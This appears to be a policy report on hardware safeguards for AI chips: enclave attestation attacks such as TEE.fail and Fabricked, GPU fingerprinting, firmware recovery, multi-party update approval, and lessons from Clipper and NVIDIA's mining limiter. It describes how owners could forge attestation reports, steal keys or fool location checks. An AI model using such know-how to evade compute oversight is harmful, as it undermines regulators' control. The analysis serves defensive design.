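| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, about $50 | Protected data exposed |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical, under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation keys; NVIDIA's checks passed without protection |
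| Fabricked | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Forged reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, low cost | Forged reports on TDX |
| Mior | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Forged reports |

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised their products would resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel said that TEE.fail "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the same about Battering RAM.

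This is a fair position for many cloud customers. A company that rents a server from Google mainly wants protection from other customers, intruders and staff who log in remotely. According to the Ritual engineer, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. The equipment for TEE.fail is cheap, but it would be hard to get it to a particular server in such a building and out again. Customers do have to trust Google to control the building, but most already do.

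Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects the makers' defence, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are meant to address. This objection applies most strongly to the industry's own product descriptions. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* says the products are designed to protect data even from malicious insiders. Some insiders can physically reach the servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers customers a "zero-trust architecture", but the protection still depends on trusting whoever has the machine.

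NVIDIA also promises more protection than Intel and AMD, whose processors its system relies on. Nertney and Mandakolathur class attaching devices to a server's memory or expansion connections as a "basic" physical attack, and they list stopping such devices from leaking data or code as a goal. But NVIDIA relies on the processor to protect the server's main memory, and Intel and AMD exclude attacks on that memory from the protection they promise. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably think that the whole system was protected against such attacks. Anyone who specifies a safeguard should therefore compare the stated limits of every component it relies on, because the weakest guarantee among them limits the whole system.

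Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and that AMD considers outside its threat model, but AMD still released fixes, some of them in December 2025. New firmware could fix that flaw but can't fix the one behind TEE.fail, so what a maker calls out of scope may depend partly on what it can repair.

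A regulator who distrusts the owner can't accept the exclusion of physical attacks. Intel and AMD tell customers to rely on the operator for physical security, but here the operator is the adversary. According to Ansari, a RAND report on hardware-enabled mechanisms makes a similar point about the H100, whose existing security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. For this regulator, a report that relies on a processor enclave is at most evidence that the owner has not yet carried out a physical attack that takes a few minutes and a few dollars per server.

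The exclusion doesn't cover Fabricked or Mior either, because both are attacks by the host's own software, which SEV-SNP is supposed to resist. Fabricked works through the motherboard's firmware, which Tom's Hardware points out is untrusted in AMD's own threat model. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists earlier software attacks on AMD's and Intel's virtual-machine enclaves from 2023 and 2024, the first years in which AI companies could buy GPUs with a protected mode. So even a cooperative owner's reports can be false if an intruder has taken over the host, although that owner will at least install the fixes.

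### Ultra HD Blu-ray and the Secret Network

A system that depends on an enclave can fail without being attacked if the manufacturer stops including the enclave in its chips. Studios allowed personal computers to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs only if the computers could keep the decryption keys from their owners, and the approved method used Intel's enclave technology, SGX. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 and dropped it from its consumer processors with the 11th generation of Core chips in 2021, but kept it in its server chips, where it had more valuable customers. CyberLink, whose PowerDVD was the main program for playing these discs, concluded that it could not support them on the newer consumer processors. People who had bought the discs, a drive and the software had to keep an older computer to play them.

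The same could happen to an AI regulation that names one manufacturer's enclave. If the manufacturer drops the enclave from its next chip, the regulator has to ban the new chip, exempt it or write a new rule. A specification can reduce this risk by stating what the report must prove and leaving the choice of technology open. It could also require manufacturers to give several years' notice before they withdraw a feature that a safeguard depends on.

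The Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, lost its protection because it relied so heavily on a single master key. Ordinary blockchains let everyone read every transaction, but Secret encrypted its transactions and let computers around the world process them inside SGX enclaves. These computers all held the same master key so that any of them could do the work. Anyone who extracted the key from one of them could read the whole network's private data, including old transactions, which a blockchain keeps permanently.

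In 2022, researchers extracted this secret through a flaw in Intel's processors that software could exploit. The WireTap team later used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network, which sent them its secret as it would to any new member. The TEE.fail team showed that they could extract the master key without a forged attestation, by attacking a single member's enclave. The Secret network's currency was worth $57 million at the time.

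The risk of a shared secret leaking grows quickly with the number of machines that hold it. If each machine has a probability *p* of being broken into in a year, the chance that a secret shared by *n* machines leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% for 100 machines and 63% for 1,000. If each of the 1,000 machines had its own secret, the expected loss would be one machine's data per year. This is a further reason for an AI safeguard to give every chip its own key, and to avoid any design in which one key decrypts reports or model weights across a whole fleet.

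Secret changed its rules after these attacks. According to the Ritual engineer, it now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without approval, while other machines must be voted in or be on an approved list. Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or started to do so, rather than admitting members based on an attestation report alone.

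### Proving who has the machine

These restrictions are a form of location check: a machine has to show that it is genuine and that it is in a secure building. The Ritual engineer distinguishes attestation, which covers the hardware and its software, from custody, which covers who controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. At the time of writing, a report from a protected virtual machine at Google contained nothing to show that the machine was Google's. Someone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get a report that looked the same.

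The proposed remedies differ mainly in who vouches for custody:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Use to a regulator who distrusts the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's signature, as at Azure | The provider | Useful if the provider is independent of the user under suspicion |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Whoever operates the processor | Little, because the suspect would sign |
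| Proof of Cloud | People who check individual machines | Useful if they are inspectors, but slow |
| List of approved processors | Whoever keeps the list | Useful if the regulator keeps it and the machines stay sealed |

Intel has published the specification for its endorsement but had not released the necessary software when the Ritual engineer wrote. Proof of Cloud plans automated checks, but so far people have to check each processor separately. Chuang and colleagues consider an approved list the stricter option, since a machine that isn't on it can't obtain any secrets.

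None of these methods repairs the enclave, and a decoy that holds a stolen key can still pass a signal-delay check.

Inspectors can check custody directly, whatever flaws a chip has. But inspections are labour-intensive, as Ansari points out, and can't provide continuous monitoring. When an attack takes minutes, an owner could extract a server's keys soon after one inspection and restore the machine long before the next. The inspector would find a normal server, but the stolen keys would still work.

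A tamper-evident enclosure helps because the evidence remains until the inspector returns, but it would have to cover the memory as well as the processor, and probably the whole server. WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all left the processor intact and exploited its connection to the memory beside it, so a seal over the processor alone would have shown no tampering. A larger enclosure makes routine repairs harder. If a memory module failed, the operator would need an inspector present or would have to break the seal and explain why.

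A designer can reduce how much depends on the enclosure by keeping the attestation key, and everything the safeguard calculates with it, out of memory that plugs into the motherboard. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip, so these attacks would not transfer to it directly. A small security module with its own memory on the chip would be better still. The owner would then need laboratory work on each chip to reach the key, which might raise the cost of the attack from dollars to thousands of dollars per chip. The enclosure would still be needed against owners who think the key is worth that much.

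### Recognising a GPU without a stored key

If any stored key might be stolen, another option is to identify the chip by something its owner can't copy. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and their small physical differences affect the timing of their work. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using these differences in place of a key.

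Before a chip is sold, the verifier gives it many random numbers, called seeds, and records its response to each. For each seed, the chip runs a short program in which its processing units compete for access to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed is the response, and it serves as the chip's fingerprint. After the sale, the verifier sends one of the recorded seeds, compares the response with the record, and measures how long the chip took. The verifier never uses the same seed twice, so the owner can't replay an old response.

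Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

This is a good result for a first test, but it is far from what a regulator would need. If a regulator checked a million chips once each and 1.2% of the checks failed, there would be 12,000 false alarms. Even with paired runs, the confidence interval allows up to 15,000. The test was harder than a regulator's task in one respect, though, because the researchers had to pick the right GPU out of 24, while a regulator would usually only need to confirm the identity of a single chip. Nobody has yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after years of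 use, or after someone moves the GPU or runs it at a different temperature.

The program's running time is a bigger problem for location checks. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. An owner who could finish the calculation 1% sooner than expected would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 8,700 kilometres. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip could then be 4,350 kilometres farther away than the verifier believed. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the function and say the method needs repeated adversarial testing. Until someone shortens the program or proves that it can't be run faster, the fingerprint is better for identifying a chip than for locating it.

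Recording the fingerprints looks practical. One check a month for five years needs 60 seeds, and running each seed eight times would take about 23 minutes per chip. Recording enough for daily checks would take about 12 hours per chip. But the verifier would have to keep its records secret, because someone who stole them could look up the right answer to any future check, for every chip in the database, without having the chips. Fingerprints therefore move part of the risk from the chips to the regulator, who may be easier to attack. With ordinary attestation, the verifier stores only public keys, so a thief who copied its database could not forge anything.

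A fingerprint also can't replace attestation when the regulator wants to know what a chip has computed, because it identifies only the chip, not its software. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related scheme for rented GPUs with no protected mode. The scheme combines a physical fingerprint with a distance check to confirm a chip's identity, type and rough location. According to the paper, it is suited to cooperative hosts and gives weaker guarantees than schemes based on a root of trust.

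Fingerprints may be most useful as a second check on the chip's identity, because an owner who had stolen a chip's key would also have to imitate its physical behaviour within the time limit. The fingerprinting program is ordinary software, so the verifier could change it after the chips were sold, but would first need new recordings from chips known to be genuine. Tee and Happel suggest developing many such programs and keeping some of them secret, so that an owner who had learned to imitate a chip on the known programs might still fail the next check.

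## Keeping a way to repair chips already in use

A stolen attestation key does less lasting harm if the manufacturer can repair the chip and give it a new key. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes Intel's repeated attempts to do this. Besides corrected code, such a repair requires a way for a remote verifier to tell corrected chips from the rest.

### From a signed update to a new certificate

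A full repair takes five steps:

1. The vendor signs the corrected firmware or microcode, and code already in the chip checks the signature before accepting it.
2. The update has a higher version number than the code it replaces, and the chip refuses to go back to a lower one.
3. The chip derives a new attestation key from its root secret and the new version number.
4. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the new key.
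5. Verifiers stop accepting reports signed with the key for the old version.

The second step, rollback protection, is necessary because firmware signed before a flaw was discovered still has a valid signature afterward, so an owner who wanted the flaw back could reinstall the old version. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) uses the term anti-rollback for methods that prevent this. In the usual method, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and does not run firmware that is too old.

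The new key lets a verifier check the firmware version without relying on the firmware to report it. AMD's earlier attestation, analysed in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019), depended on a version number that the chip's security processor reported, according to documentation from the software company enclaive. An attacker who controlled the processor's firmware could report any number. AMD now derives the key from a secret in the chip's fuses and the version numbers of all the relevant components, so each combination of versions has its own key.

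These keys come from a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In a simplified scheme with versions up to 100, the chip applies the function *H* to its root secret to get the key for version 100, applies *H* to that key to get the key for version 99, and so on, so *K*<sub>*v*</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>*v*+1</sub>). Permanent circuits or code do this before the firmware starts, and pass on only the key for the version about to run. Version 7 can use its key to calculate the key for version 6, but would have to reverse *H* to get the key for version 8. An attacker who steals the version 7 key therefore can't pretend to have installed version 8.

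In *TEE*, the Intel engineer Anati (2016) describes the same property in SGX. Updated code can still read data that the older version encrypted, but the older version can't calculate the newer version's keys.

An IETF wiki page explains that AMD issues a separate certificate for each chip and firmware version. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) also covers revoking certificates and fetching them in advance for new firmware versions. To certify a key that a chip has not yet derived, the manufacturer has to calculate the key itself or keep a record of its public half. If it keeps the chips' root secrets to calculate keys, the database holding them needs at least as much protection as the chips.

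None of this helps a verifier if a security fix doesn't change the version number. In a footnote to an August 2026 bulletin on a flaw in its security processor's firmware, AMD says that one package for its Milan server processors did not change the boot loader's version number. A verifier therefore can't tell from that number alone whether an owner has installed the package.

### How long one recovery took

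In 2022, researchers extracted the Secret Network's master key through a well-documented flaw called ÆPIC Leak. The dates come from the researchers' own website, SGX.Fail, titled *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

| Date | Event | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers report the flaw to Intel | −247 |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret stops admitting new machines | 56 |
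| 2 November 2022 | Secret readmits processor types without the flaw | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's recovery takes effect for some products | 112 |
| January 2023 | Recovery reaches popular servers and desktops | 145 to 175 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for the recovery | 210 |

Two months after disclosure, affected machines could still pass Intel's check as fully trusted. Intel brought the recovery forward only after van Schaik and colleagues reported their attack using the flaw. Until then, Secret could protect itself only by refusing machines, because attestation reports didn't show which ones had the fix.

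The recovery also came too late to protect secrets that the machines already held. Anyone who had joined the network with a vulnerable machine before October could extract the master key later. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable. If a regulator or developer sends a flawed AI chip the key to a model's weights, replacing the chip's attestation key later won't undo that.

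Much of the delay in such recoveries came from how updates reached the machines. On the older SGX systems, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started, so microcode that the operating system loaded later couldn't raise the version number. The update had to be part of the BIOS, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine, and each computer maker had to test and release it for each product.

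Van Schaik and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and dated the fixes for six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer had a median delay of 52 days after disclosure, ranging from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install one. Microsoft released operating-system updates for three of the six flaws within a week.

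Intel has since removed some of these delays. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that some fixes can take effect on a running machine if the operating system supports this, while others still need a new BIOS and a restart. Intel also publishes new reference data on the day of disclosure for verifiers who ask for it, but those who use the default setting get it 12 months later. Until 10 February 2027, verifiers on the default setting will still accept machines without the TDX fixes that Intel disclosed in February 2026.

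Old reference data now stays valid for longer. Fortanix, a security company, says the period was originally six weeks at most, then six months for a recovery in March 2024 and 12 months for another in November 2024. Before Intel changed the system, a verifier who relied only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell which edition of the data someone had supplied. An AI regulator should therefore fetch the data directly, or specify the oldest edition it will accept, and not rely on a copy from the chip's owner.

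Intel allows these grace periods because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users. CyberLink, the maker of the Blu-ray player PowerDVD, went further and accepted out-of-date machines. Van Schaik and colleagues used one such machine to extract the keys that protected the discs.

### When new keys don't restore trust

This procedure works when the flaw is above the root secret, the update closes the leak, and the code that checks updates and derives keys is sound. A boot ROM flaw may compromise that code. An update can't close the leak that TEE.fail exploits, because Intel can't change the faulty memory encryption, so an attacker could steal a replacement key the same way.

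A leak of the root secret is worse. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the root seed behind AMD's versioned keys from a Milan processor, using software alone. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. A higher version number is then no proof that the chip's firmware was updated. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificates if it knows which seed has leaked, but it can't learn that from the forged reports. A cautious regulator would have to distrust every chip of the affected type, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

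Caliptra, the open design for a root of trust, offers partial protection by letting the operator write a second secret into the fuses when the chip arrives. The chip uses both secrets to derive one of its identity keys. The Open Compute Project points out that this protects against someone who copied the factory's secret earlier in the supply chain. It doesn't protect against a later attack that reads both secrets. If the regulator distrusts the operator, an inspector would have to write the second secret.

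### The flaw in AMD's update check

Researchers at Google found that AMD processors did not properly check signatures on new microcode. The faulty check, which was in ROM, let someone with administrator rights load microcode that AMD had not written. AMD said this could expose or alter the contents of protected virtual machines. The flaw's severity score was 7.2 out of 10. An intruder would first have to obtain administrator rights, but the owner of an AI server already has them.

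The EntrySign flaw affected five generations of processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Google reported it on 25 September 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and AMD began sending fixes to computer makers 79 days later, on 13 December. On 21 January 2025, a Google researcher noticed that an Asus update page had mentioned the undisclosed flaw, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. AMD and Google published their findings on 3 February. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April, while it was still preparing a fix for its newest server processors.

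AMD could not rewrite the ROM in processors it had already sold, so an updated BIOS loads new microcode early in start-up, and that microcode checks later updates properly. On some products, AMD also updated the security processor's firmware so that a customer's virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the mitigation is on.

The repair caused a problem for machines whose owners had not updated the BIOS. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that these machines can't verify AMD's new signature format, so they can't load newer microcode. AMD gave them a last compatible version, dated 27 October 2025, to keep them from falling back to the much older microcode in their BIOS. They have missed all microcode fixes since that date. In April 2026, Ubuntu had the necessary changes in its newest release but was still working on earlier ones.

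EntrySign is strong evidence that the code that checks updates needs at least as much testing as the safeguard itself. AMD's response was good enough for cloud customers, who can refuse to send data to a machine without the fix. It would be a weaker way to enforce an operating licence, because an owner who wanted to run altered microcode could keep the old BIOS. A verifier might notice this, but the fix would not stop the chip from running.

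### What "no choice but to update" requires

CNAS says its security module, which blocks chips with outdated firmware, could leave owners "no choice but to update". To do that, the module would have to be sound itself, control something the chip needs, and keep working despite the flaw the update is meant to fix. An owner who has already used the flaw to bypass the module can ignore every later update.

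The module also needs a way to detect outdated firmware. Without a network connection, a chip can check the signature on an update but can't detect that a newer version exists. If the chip needs a licence that expires, the licensing authority can refuse to renew it until the chip sends an attestation report with the new version number. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar arrangement, making renewal depend on evidence that the owner has kept to the agreed rules. Both arrangements need a reliable clock or usage counter that the owner can't reset, and an attestation key that nobody has stolen.

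Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs new firmware regularly, for example every three months. If a fix takes *D* days to prepare and the interval is *T* days, a chip can run with a known flaw for up to *D* + *T* days. Taking the 52-day median for BIOS updates as *D*, this gives:

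| Update interval | Longest time with a known flaw |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 142 days |
| 30 days | 82 days |
| 7 days | 59 days |

Most of the benefit comes from shortening the interval to a month. After that, the time needed to prepare the fix matters more, and short intervals add a risk of their own. With a seven-day interval, a problem at the authority lasting just over a week would stop every chip.

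The interval in this proposal is programmable, so regulators could shorten it in an emergency. But if the change comes in a firmware update, a chip that has just updated may not receive it for another three months. A short licence is more useful in an emergency because the authority can change the conditions for the next renewal without waiting for new firmware.

Forced updating can also turn a vendor's mistakes into outages. Intel planned to start enforcing an update on 19 July 2022, but postponed it because some products had functional problems with the update. In May 2025, Intel mistakenly required some machines to install a new BIOS when a lighter update should have been enough, and it planned a correction for August. The mistake affected only verifiers who had asked for the early data, and its direct effect was a worse attestation result. If a licence had depended on the same check,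 properly updated chips could have stopped computing for almost three months.

### Updates that several parties must approve

Whoever can force an update can also change what the chip allows. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse" and propose that several major states approve its rules. Petrie and Aarne's design already requires a set number of named parties to approve each update. Different kinds of update could need different approvals.

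The number of approvals required affects the risks of both abuse and delay. If each of *n* parties independently has a chance *c* of signing something improper, perhaps because someone has stolen its key, the chance that at least *m* of them do so is the sum of C(*n*, *k*)*c*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *c*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> for *k* from *m* to *n*. The same formula gives the chance that too many parties fail to sign a necessary fix. The table uses invented figures for five parties, each with a 2% chance of signing an improper update and a 10% chance of not signing an urgent fix in time.

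| Approvals required | Chance of an improper update | Chance that a fix is late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | Below 0.000001% | 41% |

On these numbers, requiring three of five parties to sign looks like a good compromise, while giving every party a veto seems to have a serious drawback. But governments don't act independently. Allies may all refuse to sign during a dispute, and a government that owns restricted chips may benefit from leaving a flaw open. Each party also has to examine the fix before signing it, and the fix may reveal the flaw. Asus had no interest in exploiting EntrySign, but its page still revealed the flaw's existence 13 days before the planned announcement.

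A faster route for emergencies would reduce the delay. For example, two of the five parties could approve a fix that lapses after 30 days unless a third agrees. The parties would have to define an emergency fix narrowly, because an update described as a security fix could also change the rules. Ideally the hardware would keep the rules in a separate area that such a fix can't alter. The chip should also wait for the third signature before raising its permanent version counter. Otherwise it couldn't return to the earlier firmware when the fix lapsed, and would have no firmware it was allowed to run.

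Petrie and Aarne would also allow updates to change the conditions for accepting later updates. This lets the parties replace a member that has lost its key, but one improper update could permanently remove every other party's say. Changes to the list of approvers should therefore need more approvals than an ordinary fix and have no emergency route.

### Terms to settle before production

The specification has to name who may sign updates, and it should require separate keys for security fixes and for changes to the rules. It also has to include a way to replace a lost or stolen key without relying on that key's owner.

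If a safeguard only reports, versioned keys are enough to handle rollback, because a verifier can see that an owner has gone back to old firmware. An operating licence needs the chip itself to refuse old firmware, which it can do by raising a counter after each update. Raising the counter immediately is risky because owners can't go back if the update is faulty. A chip could instead install the update and report the new version straight away, then raise the counter after a few weeks of normal use. If the counter uses one fuse per step, the designer must also estimate how many steps the chip will need. Intel's last three recovery rounds began in May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026, an average of one every four and a half months. At that rate, a chip in service for ten years would need about 27 steps.

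The time limit for unpatched chips should depend on the flaw and the owner. Intel's documentation gives 30 days as a typical grace period for verifiers, which is reasonable for a cooperative operator with a large fleet. Twelve months is far too long for a flaw that exposes attestation keys when the owner has a reason to steal them. Some server makers will take longer than others to release updates, so the limit could run from the day a working update exists for each model, with a fixed final date for all of them. After that date, a verifier would reject an unpatched chip's reports, and an authority would stop renewing its licence.

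Chips without a network connection can follow the same rules if someone carries the messages. An operator could bring the update in on a storage device, take the chip's signed report out, and return with a new licence. The verifier can fetch the new certificate separately, so the chip doesn't have to contact the manufacturer. At an isolated site with thousands of chips, the operator could collect all the reports in one trip, but the licences would have to last long enough to cover the journey and any delay. The licences still need to expire, because an owner of smuggled chips would not make the trip and could otherwise keep running the flawed firmware for as long as the hardware lasted.

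## Deciding who controls the safeguard

Operating licences and forced updates depend on signing keys, and whoever holds those keys decides what the chips are allowed to do. Owners who distrust the key holder have a reason to buy other chips or try to bypass the safeguard. The US government faced this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to build police access into telephones. NVIDIA faced a milder version in 2021, when it tried to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying its graphics cards.

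### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary way to protect private calls and business secrets without protecting terrorists and drug dealers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the system in a hurry because AT&T had announced a device in 1992 that encrypted calls and gave the police no way to listen in. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the originals. The government also had leverage over other manufacturers. US law treated encryption as a munition, so they needed a licence to export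 it, and products with Clipper would get one more easily. Even so, AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product.

Clipper relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key:

1. At a secure facility, officials wrote a different secret key into each chip and split a copy of it into two shares. Two government agencies kept one share each.
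2. At the start of a call, the chip sent an access field. This contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, and the chip's serial number. A further key, which was the same in every compatible chip, encrypted the whole field.
3. Police who intercepted the call used the common key to read the serial number. They sent it to both agencies with proof of their legal authority.
4. The agencies released their shares. Together these gave the chip's key, which unlocked the key for the call.

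The split used an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. One share, *S*<sub>1</sub>, was a random 80-bit string, and the other was *S*<sub>2</sub> = *K* ⊕ *S*<sub>1</sub>, where *K* is the chip's 80-bit key. Combining the two shares with exclusive-or gives *K* back. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because all 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys (about 10<sup>24</sup>) remain equally likely.

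Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the two agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, guarded the shares in 1994. An officer from each agency had to be in the room while technicians programmed the chips, and if one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave. Each session used fresh random numbers. The officers took back four encrypted copies of each agency's shares, two for its main store and two for a backup, and opening the safes required two people. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. They say they are not assessing how well the precautions would work, so their article is better evidence of what the procedures were than of how secure they were.

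### Blaze's finding and the end of Clipper

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, samples of a newer encryption card with a similar chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if the message included a valid access field. In 1994, Blaze found that the check on this field was too weak. Users could get a chip to accept a false field that was useless to the police and still exchange encrypted messages with people whose devices worked normally.

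That June, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* emphasised that the flaw did not let anyone read another person's messages. NIST also quoted Blaze's estimate that the method took 28 minutes, too long to wait for a phone call to connect. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would find it easier to use a different device. According to Denning and Smid, production versions of the card would have a defence against the method.

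This answer was reasonable for telephone users, whose privacy was intact, but poor for the police, because the criminals they most wanted to hear were the most likely to use a different device. For an AI chip, a 28-minute delay would offer almost no protection, since a single bypass could give the owner years of use.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the scheme would have failed anyway. The growing store of keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Software could already encrypt calls at almost no extra cost, while Clipper needed special hardware. Critics also asked why anyone should trust a secret algorithm from the NSA. The White House had hurt its case by declining to say whether it would restrict stronger encryption if the voluntary scheme failed. The government tried several times to revive key escrow in other forms, but by the end of the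 decade it had given up and relaxed its export rules.

The police also needed Clipper less than they had feared. Blaze notes that they encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from getting the evidence. That was before encrypted messaging became common on phones.

Clipper's cost problem applies less to AI chips, because free software can't replace a data-centre GPU. But a regulator that controlled most of the world's AI chips would hold keys at least as attractive to thieves as Clipper's were, and foreign owners would have more reason than Americans did to distrust a US agency.

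### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that too few were left for gamers. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that NVIDIA would halve the Ethereum mining speed of its new RTX 3060 card and sell separate products to professional miners. The card went on sale on 25 February.

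NVIDIA was confident that owners could not remove the limit. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes the company's statement to *PC Gamer*, which described a "secure handshake" between the card's silicon, its firmware and its driver, the software that the operating system uses to control the card.

Within three weeks, NVIDIA undid part of the limit by mistake. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that a driver released for developers still contained internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA's signature on it was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew it, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. An unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining companies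 preferred Linux, and because some of NVIDIA's other checks still worked.

NVIDIA then extended the limit to newly made cards of three other models, and its partners labelled the boxes "Lite Hash Rate", according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards people had already bought kept their full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and in October NVIDIA released a driver without the limit.

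The limit failed in 2021 because the rightful key holder signed the wrong file, not because anyone stole a key. An AI safeguard needs protection against the same mistake. The manufacturer could sign its internal test software with a separate key that chips sold to customers reject. Permissions should also expire, so that one issued by mistake stops working after a few weeks.

The mining limit was easy to remove once it had no purpose, because NVIDIA had put at least part of it in the driver. If the company had built the whole limit into fixed circuits, the cards would still mine at half speed today.

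### The dispute over tracking AI chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA had designed the AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentions US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and cites unnamed US experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The notice identifies no particular flaw in the H20.

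NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors, and later argued more broadly in print against building controls into hardware. It says a hard-wired kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and owners could never remove. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA cites Clipper as proof that such schemes fail, but does not object to optional software that users control.

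The industry also objects on practical grounds. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA as a member, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. In November, however, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what the Act requires. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but said they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

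Supporters of the Act say the comparison with Clipper is wrong. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that signal-delay checks differ from Clipper in three ways:

- They need only a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware.
- They reveal a chip's approximate location, to within about 50 miles, and nothing about its work.
- Companies would run them openly, while Clipper was a government programme with a secret algorithm.

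### How well the arguments hold up

The claim that tracking may be infeasible is now hard to defend. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that developers had demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips. This is better evidence than Foster's account, which is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the Act. However, nobody has tested the method across a worldwide fleet.

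Cost is a weak objection too. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is more than the IAPS figure Ansari cites, but even the upper end would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each.

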